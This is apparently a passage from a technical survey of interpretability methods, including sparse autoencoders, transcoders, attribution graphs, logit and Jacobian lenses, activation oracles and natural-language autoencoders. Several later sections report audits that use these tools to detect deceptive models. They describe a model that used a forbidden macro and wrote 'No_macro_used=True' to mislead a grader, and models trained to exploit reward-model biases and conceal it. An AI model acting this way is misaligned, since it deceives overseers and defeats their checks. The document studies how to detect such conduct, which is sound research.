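However, these directions were not really random, because a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves 36% of a direction's squared length free to change. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. With a fully random decoder, explained variance fell to 0.58 and the editing score was 0.57–0.62 instead of 0.72–0.74, so training the directions does help. Of these comparisons, the strongest evidence against SAEs is from probing with a single latent, where the random decoder matched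 the ordinary SAE at 0.70. Among 73,728 latents, some will line up with almost any common concept by chance.

A stricter control is to randomise the language model. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that automated interpretability scores were similar for SAEs trained on real transformers and on transformers with random weights. This is probably because an SAE can find latents for particular words even in random layers, and such latents are easy to describe. The score measures whether a description fits a latent, not whether the latent reflects what the model has learned.

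### Searching for unknown concepts

The main defence of SAEs is that most of these tests used tasks to which they are poorly suited. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, note that in detection and steering the researcher names the concept in advance, which lets other methods use that knowledge. For detection, a probe trained on the original activations has at least as much information as one trained on a compressed version of them. For steering, the researcher can use a prompt, which developers train models to follow. SAEs are more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought of, which a probe can't do, because they supply thousands of candidates from which the researcher can pick those that predict the outcome of interest.

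Mistakes also do less harm when a latent is used to suggest hypotheses than when it is used as a detector. If a latent labelled "surprise" seems to predict which headlines people click on, a researcher can mark the surprising headlines directly and check. The latent is still useful for suggesting the hypothesis even if it missed half of those headlines.

Peng and colleagues describe several discoveries of this kind:

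- Rajiv Movva and colleagues used SAEs on headlines to find concepts that predict how many readers engage with them. Their method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases or asking a language model, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful.
- The same group studied data in which people choose between two answers from a model. Toxic answers won surprisingly often, and answers that stressed environmental sustainability tended to lose.
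- Another team compared two sizes of the model OLMo 2 and found that the larger one was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would".
- In models of proteins, latents that predict heat stability have suggested how a protein's structure affects its function.
- Anthropic researchers found that a model writing a couplet already had a latent for "rabbit" active at the end of the first line, before it wrote the second line ending in that word. Interventions confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. They used transcoders, a close relative of SAEs.

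Most of these discoveries are about data, which the language model was used to read. Only the rhyme result explains how a model computes something. The headline study has the most convincing method because it compared its approach with rivals. Language models have improved a great deal since then, however, so asking one for hypotheses may now be a stronger baseline.

Some discoveries made with SAEs can also be made with simpler methods. Using a latent, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a well-known set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical contained many wrong labels. The majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. Using another latent, they found that the AI texts in a dataset for telling human from AI writing ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. In both cases, the researchers reached the same finding by looking at the text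 that most activated an ordinary logistic regression. However, the grammar latent was considerably more accurate than the regression on the mislabelled sentences.

The distinction between known and unknown concepts does not explain every result. In the tests on artificial data, the SAEs had to discover features without any information about them, and three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the features. An SAE can suggest useful ideas without reliably showing what is missing.

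### A simpler decomposition

If the value lies in having a list of candidates, a cheaper method might supply one. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, used semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation. They put the neuron activations of one MLP layer for $n$ tokens into a matrix $A$ and approximate it as

$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0$$

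Each column of $Z$ is a feature, made from a small group of neurons that tend to be active together. Each column of $Y$ gives the amount of each feature in one token. The method has no encoder to train, and $Y$ shows directly which tokens produced a feature.

With 100 features per layer on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, the method detected concepts about as well as large public SAEs and better than SAEs of the same size trained on the same text. In steering, it beat the SAEs at every layer tested and often beat difference in means. The steering comparison uses each feature's best result across seven strengths and both signs, which inflates the scores of all the methods.

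The groups of neurons may also help explain feature splitting. In GPT-2 Large, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core set of neurons. Amplifying this core raised the scores of all seven days, while amplifying the neurons specific to Saturday mainly raised the score of "Saturday". Shafran and colleagues therefore suggest that splitting may partly reflect how the model builds specific concepts from general ones, rather than being only a fault of SAEs.

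The experiments didn't test the method on the discovery tasks, and they used fewer than 500 features, which may be too few. The rhyme result depended on a latent specific to rabbits, and a latent for animals in general would not have shown that the model had already chosen its word. 100 broad features may be easier to label and steer with than 73,728 narrow ones, but less likely to include the one an investigator needs.

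### Where this leaves the claims for SAEs

The most ambitious claim, that an SAE recovers the model's own list of features, has failed for current designs. Probes built from SAE latents have also not generalised better than ordinary probes, as had been hoped. In MIB, SAE features were worse than plain dimensions at locating specified variables. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between 2023 and 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores, too small to distinguish from noise. A future design could support the claim about recovering the model's features if it clearly beat partly random dictionaries and recovered rare features in artificial data, but better reconstruction or a higher description score would not be enough.

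Steering with sparse autoencoders can work better than *AxBench* first suggested, because the results depend heavily on choosing and labelling the latents well. A prompt is still the better choice for someone who only wants a model to mention a topic.

Researchers have done little to test whether SAEs are the best way to discover unexpected things about a model. To find out, they would need to give investigators the same model and the same amount of time but different tools: SAEs, labelled neurons, matrix factorisation, or just a language model that reads the outputs. They would then count the discoveries that later experiments confirm. Auditing games come closest to such a test.

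## Tracing computation through a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can show that a feature for Dallas and a feature for Texas are both active, but not whether the first caused the second. MLP blocks with thousands of neurons separate the two features, and an SAE describes the activations at only one point in the model. To study the computation between two points, researchers can train a sparse network to imitate the MLP block that performs it.

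### Building a replacement model

A transcoder takes the same input as an MLP block and predicts the block's output. It is built like an SAE, but researchers usually call its latents "features."

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version at Anthropic. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

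$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the predicted MLP output. Training balances error against sparsity, as in an SAE, with the error summed over all layers.

Cross-layer transcoders give shorter explanations because their features can write to several layers. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder reduced these to features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it may leave out part of the model's real computation. For example, it doesn't show that Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature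 and that the two groups then strengthened each other, as they did in the longer version.

Replacing every MLP output with its prediction, while leaving attention unchanged, gives a replacement model. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model produced the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted incorrectly or with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher.

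That is still too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They add the transcoder's errors back as fixed terms, and hold the attention weights and the scaling factors of the residual stream at their values from the original run. The error terms guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

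### Computing and pruning the graph

In the local replacement model, the total input to a feature $t$ is a plain sum over everything earlier:

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of source $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the fixed weight from $s$ to $t$ on this prompt. An attribution graph draws each term as an arrow. Its nodes are the active features at each text position, the token embeddings, the error terms and the likeliest outputs. If a Dallas feature has activation 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a Texas feature, the arrow between them is worth 3. If an error term adds −0.5, the Texas feature receives 2.5 in total.

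Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. To find the ones that matter, the researchers drop the signs and rescale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the matrix of these values, the influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 40% of its input directly from Texas and 60% from a feature that promotes saying Austin, and that feature gets half of its input from Texas. The influence of Texas on the answer is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7.

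By default, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the arrows responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly one node in ten and one arrow in 500. There are often still hundreds of nodes, which people sort by hand into groups with similar roles.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completes with "Austin". The model might work out the state first, or it might have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

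In the graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin.

To check the graph, the researchers intervened in Haiku itself. They had labelled and grouped the features before seeing any results. Setting the Dallas features to a negative multiple of their original value weakened the Texas features but barely affected those for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento".

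The swap is the strongest of these tests because it predicts one particular wrong answer. The effects of one group of features on the next are weaker evidence, because the same weights determine both the direct arrows and, with attention held fixed, the results of an intervention, so the two will almost inevitably agree. Ameisen and colleagues say the real test is whether the effects further along the chain also appear. They also typically tried an intervention at several layers and reported the one with the largest effect.

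Broader tests on the 18-layer model gave mixed results. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. But the same change to the local replacement model and to the original model had reasonably similar effects only one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), and the effects diverged much more after several layers. A graph is therefore less reliable for the long chains of steps that make it interesting than for single steps.

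### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The researchers found features for planned rhymes in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word.

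Attention causes many of the failures. Because the method holds the attention weights constant, a graph shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. For example, Haiku answered "B" when asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traced this answer to a feature active just after "(B)" but did not show how the model picked out 1945. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring model internals, now offers a tool from the group OpenMOSS that adds attention to the graphs.

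Reconstruction errors cause other traces to fail. The Haiku transcoder had a normalised error of 21.7%. A path traced back to an error term ends there, because error terms have no incoming arrows. When Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

A graph also omits features that were inactive because something suppressed them. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invents an answer, researchers have to explain why those features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin", but this method requires researchers to guess what to compare.

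Given these gaps, Lindsey and colleagues warn that finding nothing alarming in a model's graphs would be only weak evidence that the model is safe.

Other groups have reproduced many of the findings on small open models. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* recovered interesting structure in how GPT-2 picks a later year, but also found hints that sparse replacements may break a mechanism down differently from the original model. A joint post from August 2025 by five organisations, with an introduction by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, gives a likely example of this difference. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, which uses a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometry,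 much as small networks do in modular addition. The graphs instead show a collection of lookup rules, which the post describes as shattering the geometry. The post adds that each graph records how the model handled one sum, not how it adds in general.

The method also requires substantial computation up front. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for the 9-billion-weight Gemma 2 would take about 3,800 hours on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Training one with 2 million features for the 2-billion-weight version would take about 210 hours.

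### Are the learned units needed?

Tracing computation through neurons requires no extra training and leaves no reconstruction error, unlike tracing it through transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did better than neurons on every measure, but they set all weakly active neurons to zero in that comparison. Arora and colleagues object in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that nobody had run the simplest comparison, applying the same tracing method to all the neurons.

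They also explain that earlier studies favoured SAEs because those studies used the individual dimensions of an MLP's output as "neurons", and nothing encourages a model to give these dimensions separate meanings. In the subject-verb agreement test, circuits built from the MLP's hidden units were about 100 times smaller than those built from its output dimensions, and RelP closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

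Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment in the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B. They found 257 influential neurons by tracing and chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had found in Haiku, and altering the activations of five of the groups changed the answer in the expected way. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

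The researchers knew which groups they were looking for, so this shows that neurons can reproduce the explanation, not that someone would have discovered it from neurons alone. Readability is a problem here too, since reproducing 80% of the model's preference in the agreement task took about 100,000 connections between neurons.

#### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) asked what transcoders had learned that the neurons didn't already provide. They studied 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion weights. One author works at Anthropic and the other was on its fellowship programme.

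They first needed a way to compare a feature with a neuron. In these models, a strongly active neuron is roughly the product of two projections of the residual stream, $g$ and $u$, and

$$gu = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(g+u)^2 - (g-u)^2\right]$$

When $g$ and $u$ are both positive, their product is large if $g+u$ is large, so the neuron responds mainly to the sum of its two input directions. When $u$ is negative, it responds mainly to their difference. The researchers therefore treated each neuron as two units, one for each sign of $u$. They called a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its input and output directions both had a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron.

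In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of all feature activations, because they were active much more often than other features. For all but one transcoder, they also made up at least 40% of the attribution graph nodes in the last third of the layers. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

Next, the researchers trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random starting weights, and counted the features that appeared in both.

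| Features in the transcoder | Features found in both runs | Share of these that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 48% |

The largest transcoder has a million features, but only about 22,000 are stable, a small gain over the layer's 20,480 neurons for such a large dictionary. About half of the stable features do not correspond to single neurons, so the transcoder does find some repeatable structure beyond them. Part of the instability may come from incomplete training, because many of the unstable features in the kind of transcoder tested had barely moved from their random starting directions.

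A third test compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the MLP's. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that gives the change in each output for a small change in each input. If a transcoder computes its output the same way as the MLP, the two matrices should be similar. The similarity was only about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Neuron features alone gave the same 0.3, and all the other features together gave about 0.05. This test covers only small changes, so a feature that matters for large ones could score badly.

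Neuron features also do important work. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the contributions of those involved in arithmetic cut accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

#### Where transcoders do better

Transcoders reconstruct a layer's output much more accurately than its most active neurons do. But when Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neuron activations and trained one linear map to correct the result, the model's predictions stayed closer to the originals than they did with transcoders. Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's behaviour.

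Transcoders are clearly better than neurons for very specific concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it, then checked the text that activated each most strongly. The feature was responding to the phrase in 75.6% of cases and the neuron in almost none, even though the neurons had an average AUROC of 0.988. In a newer mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons, the figure for neurons rose to 20.1%.

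Transcoders can also separate meanings that neurons mix. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", it used three neurons that each had several meanings. The transcoder combined small groups of neurons into features specific to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features.

For late layers, it makes sense to start with neurons and train a transcoder only if the neurons are too coarse. This advice is less certain for the cross-layer transcoders used to make the Haiku graphs, because most of the evidence comes from single-layer transcoders. In a preliminary look at two cross-layer transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less.

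### Splitting the weights

Transcoders and SAEs are fitted to activations, so their results depend on the text used for training and need not reflect the parts the network is built from. Parameter decomposition splits the weights instead. In 2025 Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

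$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

Each piece reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. For every input, a small extra network estimates how necessary each piece is, as a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

$$m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A necessary piece stays intact, and an unnecessary one can shrink by any amount. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, keep the output the same whatever the random numbers are, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input.

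Multiplying pieces by random numbers helps reveal those that only seem unnecessary. If two pieces contribute 3 and −3, removing both does not change the output. Multiplying them by 0.2 and 0.9 changes their total from 0 to 0.6 − 2.7 = −2.1, which shows that the output does depend on them. Goodfire's later method, VPD, searches for the most damaging multipliers instead of using random ones.

The pieces add up to the real weights, so there is no unexplained error term, and the same procedure works on attention matrices. It also leaves the model unchanged, so the model loses no capability. The main drawback is the compute needed to train the decomposition, which requires running the model repeatedly with different pieces weakened. SPD's first tests were on toy networks, and later work has reached only small language models, far smaller than Haiku.

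### Training models to be sparse

A developer can also train a model to be easier to trace. In November 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about 999 in 1,000 weights are zero. The circuits for simple Python coding tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance.

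One circuit closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark. An early neuron detects that a quotation mark has appeared, and another distinguishes single from double marks. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the mark's type from the second neuron. The circuit explains both where the model attends and what it copies, which Haiku's graphs could not do.

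Gao and colleagues estimated that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited activations instead of weights. Its main model was trained on short children's stories and has five layers with 8,192 neurons each, of which only eight can be active at any position. Given a description of a neuron, a language model predicted whether the neuron was active on new text with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. For 14 of 15 further prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce at least 95% of the probability the model gave its answer, and the median was 12.

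This model needed eight times as many neurons as the ordinary model. Across the 35 models trained, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep performance the same. Nobody knows whether this holds for models trained on more than simple stories.

Such a model can also be used to test transcoders, because its active neurons are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer, giving each the correct number of units and the correct sparsity. The closest transcoder features had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 to the real neurons' output directions, compared with 0.465 for the SAE. This supports Anthropic's choice of transcoders over SAEs for tracing. But the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, even though it had almost the same form as the layer and could have copied it nearly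 exactly. Its error in reproducing the layer's output was only 1%, so a transcoder can reproduce a layer's output very accurately with features that don't match the layer's neurons.

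## Translating activations into text

People need labels to understand neurons and learned features. Other methods turn an activation directly into words, without labels. These range from using a single matrix to list the words most closely tied to the activation to having a language model write several paragraphs about it.

### Three lenses

The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, takes a transformer's last step early. It applies the final rescaling and the output matrix $W_U$, which normally turn the last layer's residual stream into token scores, to the stream $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer $\ell$:

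$$\text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

The logit lens applies the model's output matrix to an activation from an earlier layer, which shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. The method needs no training, but it relies on every layer using the same directions for the same things, which is roughly true in the last layers and often false in earlier ones. Suppose an early layer represents Mars as (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and the output matrix maps (0, 1) to "Mars" but (1, 0) to the fragment "vah". The logit lens then gives "vah" for the early layer's activation, even though it represents Mars.

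The tuned lens, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, learns a correction for each layer. It replaces $h_\ell$ with $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$, where $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are trained on ordinary text to make the resulting predictions match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This objective favors a lens that predicts the final answer from early clues, even if the layer itself represents an intermediate step.

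Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, at Anthropic. They measured how a small change in the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the final stream at that position and every later one. They then averaged the resulting matrices over positions and 1,000 passages of ordinary text:

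$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

In the example, $J_\ell$ turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), so the lens gives "Mars". Because of the averaging, the lens lists words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later, across many contexts.

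On one prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before answering "red". At successive layers, the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red". The logit lens gave only fragments in the first 58% of the layers, but later gave "Mars" and "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the layers onwards. Across six sets of prompts with a known intermediate step, the J-lens identified that step most reliably and the tuned lens least reliably. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's actual next token, and the J-lens was worst.

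The J-lens directions also affect what the model says. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of a sport and name it, the lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer, and swapping that direction for the "Rugby" one changed the answer to "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps put the new item among the model's top five answers in 88% of trials. The researchers also split ordinary concept vectors into a part made of a few J-lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. When both parts were the same size, the first succeeded in 59% of trials and the remainder in 5%.

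In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" that the model had not written, and removing the directions for those words sometimes exposed harmful behaviour. In a model trained to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers, the lens showed "reward" and "bias".

The lens can show only concepts that have a single token, so "blackmail" appears as "black". Its output is a list of words, such as "spider, legs, eight", which doesn't show how they relate. In the first third of the layers, the output is mostly noise. The lens also misses information that the model uses automatically. When Sonnet continued a story in the past tense, "past" never appeared in the output, but it did appear when Sonnet was asked when the story took place. The absence of a word is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

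Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues wrote a commentary on the paper, as did Neel Nanda, whose commentary includes an independent replication of some findings on an open-weight model. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports a failed replication on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues mostly studied large production models and don't know how their findings change with model size.

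### Asking a language model to read an activation

A language model can describe an activation in sentences, which can convey more than a list of tokens. Patchscopes, which Asma Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes an activation from one run and inserts it into the model's run on a different prompt, such as "Tell me about x", in place of the activation for "x". The model then continues the text. The model isn't trained for this task, so the results depend heavily on the prompt.

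LatentQA, which Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt introduced the same year, adds a training step. In each synthetic training conversation, a system prompt gives the assistant a trait, such as talking like a pirate. A copy of the model receives activations from the conversation and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to produce the known answer.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on about a million examples so that they could answer questions of any kind. They combined the LatentQA conversations with yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets and a task that needs no labels, which is to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the text that produced the activations. In every case, the oracle learns to produce the right text. The activation $v$ enters through a placeholder token whose own activation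 is $h$:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The rescaling gives $v$ the same length as $h$, so one oracle can read activations from different layers. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 GPU-hours on a newer type of GPU for a model with 70 billion.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models fine-tuned to keep secrets, although the oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models. Twenty of the fine-tuned models gave hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For models following a hidden instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than the best black-box method, which had the model continue a user's message that began with words like "The secret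 is".

In another test, the oracle received the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's on the same prompt. An agent using the oracle's answers could typically identify the kind of bad advice the fine-tuned model had learned to give, such as bad financial advice. The agent did about as well with the oracle as with an existing method that needed tuning for every task.

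### Natural-language autoencoders

An oracle needs a question, and its training needs known answers. A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) needs neither. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one copy of the language model, the verbalizer $V$, turns an activation into text. A second copy, the reconstructor $R$, sees only this text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average error:

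$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - R(V(h))\big\rVert^2$$

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

This objective does not require readable text, and some early runs produced gibberish while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore had Claude Opus 4.5 read truncated passages and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They first trained both copies on these lists, then used a penalty to keep the verbalizer close to that starting point. About 95% of the training text resembled ordinary pretraining data, and the rest came from transcripts used to train earlier Claude models. Explained variance was 0.3–0.4 after training on the lists and later rose to 0.6–0.8.

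Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. For one such prompt, the NLA descriptions of the model's activations mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they found such examples.

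In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro in its code despite an instruction not to, and added a line reading "No_macro_used=True". The text descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, which the model's output never mentioned.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted behaviour: it had learned to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. One such bias was a preference for recipes with chocolate. AI agents with an NLA could identify the underlying cause of the model's behaviour without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. The NLA didn't help the agents find significantly more of the individual biases, and an NLA trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models at all. In *Would This Change Your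 Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied behaviours that nobody had planted and found that neither NLAs nor activation oracles helped an agent predict the effect of changing a prompt.

NLAs also take a lot of compute. The reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-weight model took a day and a half on 16 GPUs, and describing each activation takes about 500 tokens.

### Why a good description may be false

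A language model can write a plausible answer even when the activation doesn't contain the information. Activation oracles rarely express uncertainty, and they can guess from the question. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, the oracle may answer "yes" based on the question alone. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted scores by about 10%.

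A reader may also recover the input text from the activation and then work out the answer itself. To test for this, Millicent Li and colleagues taught models facts about invented people and gave them prompts containing only a name. LatentQA did not do significantly better than chance. In Karvonen and colleagues' version of the test, activation oracles answered about 14% of open questions correctly on open models, compared with about 5% for Patchscopes. On Haiku 3.5, the oracles reached 35%. They therefore recover some knowledge that isn't in the text, but most of their answers are wrong.

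NLAs aren't given a question from which they could guess an answer, but their objective can reward false descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recreate the activation. Suppose the verbalizer names King Jungjong whenever a text is about Korea's Joseon dynasty. The reconstructor can learn to turn that name into an activation for the dynasty in general, and reconstruction is then accurate even if the text never mentions the king. Similarly, Michael Zhang and Alex Turner found in practice that NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well, though their descriptions differed in plausibility.

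Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, had a language model compare the claims in NLA descriptions with the source text. In the four NLAs Anthropic had released for open models, the text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of claims. For a sentence giving a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description offered three other names. However, a different model could use the descriptions to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96.6% of the time. The 76% to 93% figures may overstate how often NLAs are wrong, because a correct claim about something the model under study had inferred could also count as unsupported.

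When Lek and colleagues trained NLAs themselves, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Neither result suggests that more training of the same kind will solve the problem.

One weakness of the objective is that it rewards only information that changes the average of the activations compatible with a description. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "left or right" rules out half the options, but the average is still zero, so the reconstructor's guess doesn't improve. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. "Left or right" is then useful because it rules out directions that the noisy copy doesn't.

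| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions are about as informative and invent less, but most of their claims still lack support.

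### Checks on the descriptions

Swapping descriptions between similar texts tests whether the descriptions carry specific information. "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book" have the same topic but different answers to who lent the book. Early in the training run by Lek and colleagues, a reader typically gave the right answer about two to three times as much probability with the matching description as with the swapped one. This ratio later rose to between three and eleven. The descriptions therefore contain more than the topic, even though some of their details are invented.

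Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims in the descriptions from false ones. Claims about themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more reliable than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim worsened reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a single claim was true. To check whether the two models were using a private code, they paraphrased the descriptions and translated them into French. Both changes barely worsened reconstruction, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

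Checks against the source text can't verify claims about what the model is planning or has recognised, which auditors care about most. Interventions can test some of these claims. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description altered the model's choice between odd and even numbers more than a random vector did. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the set-up and did not seem to recur on the public version of the model.

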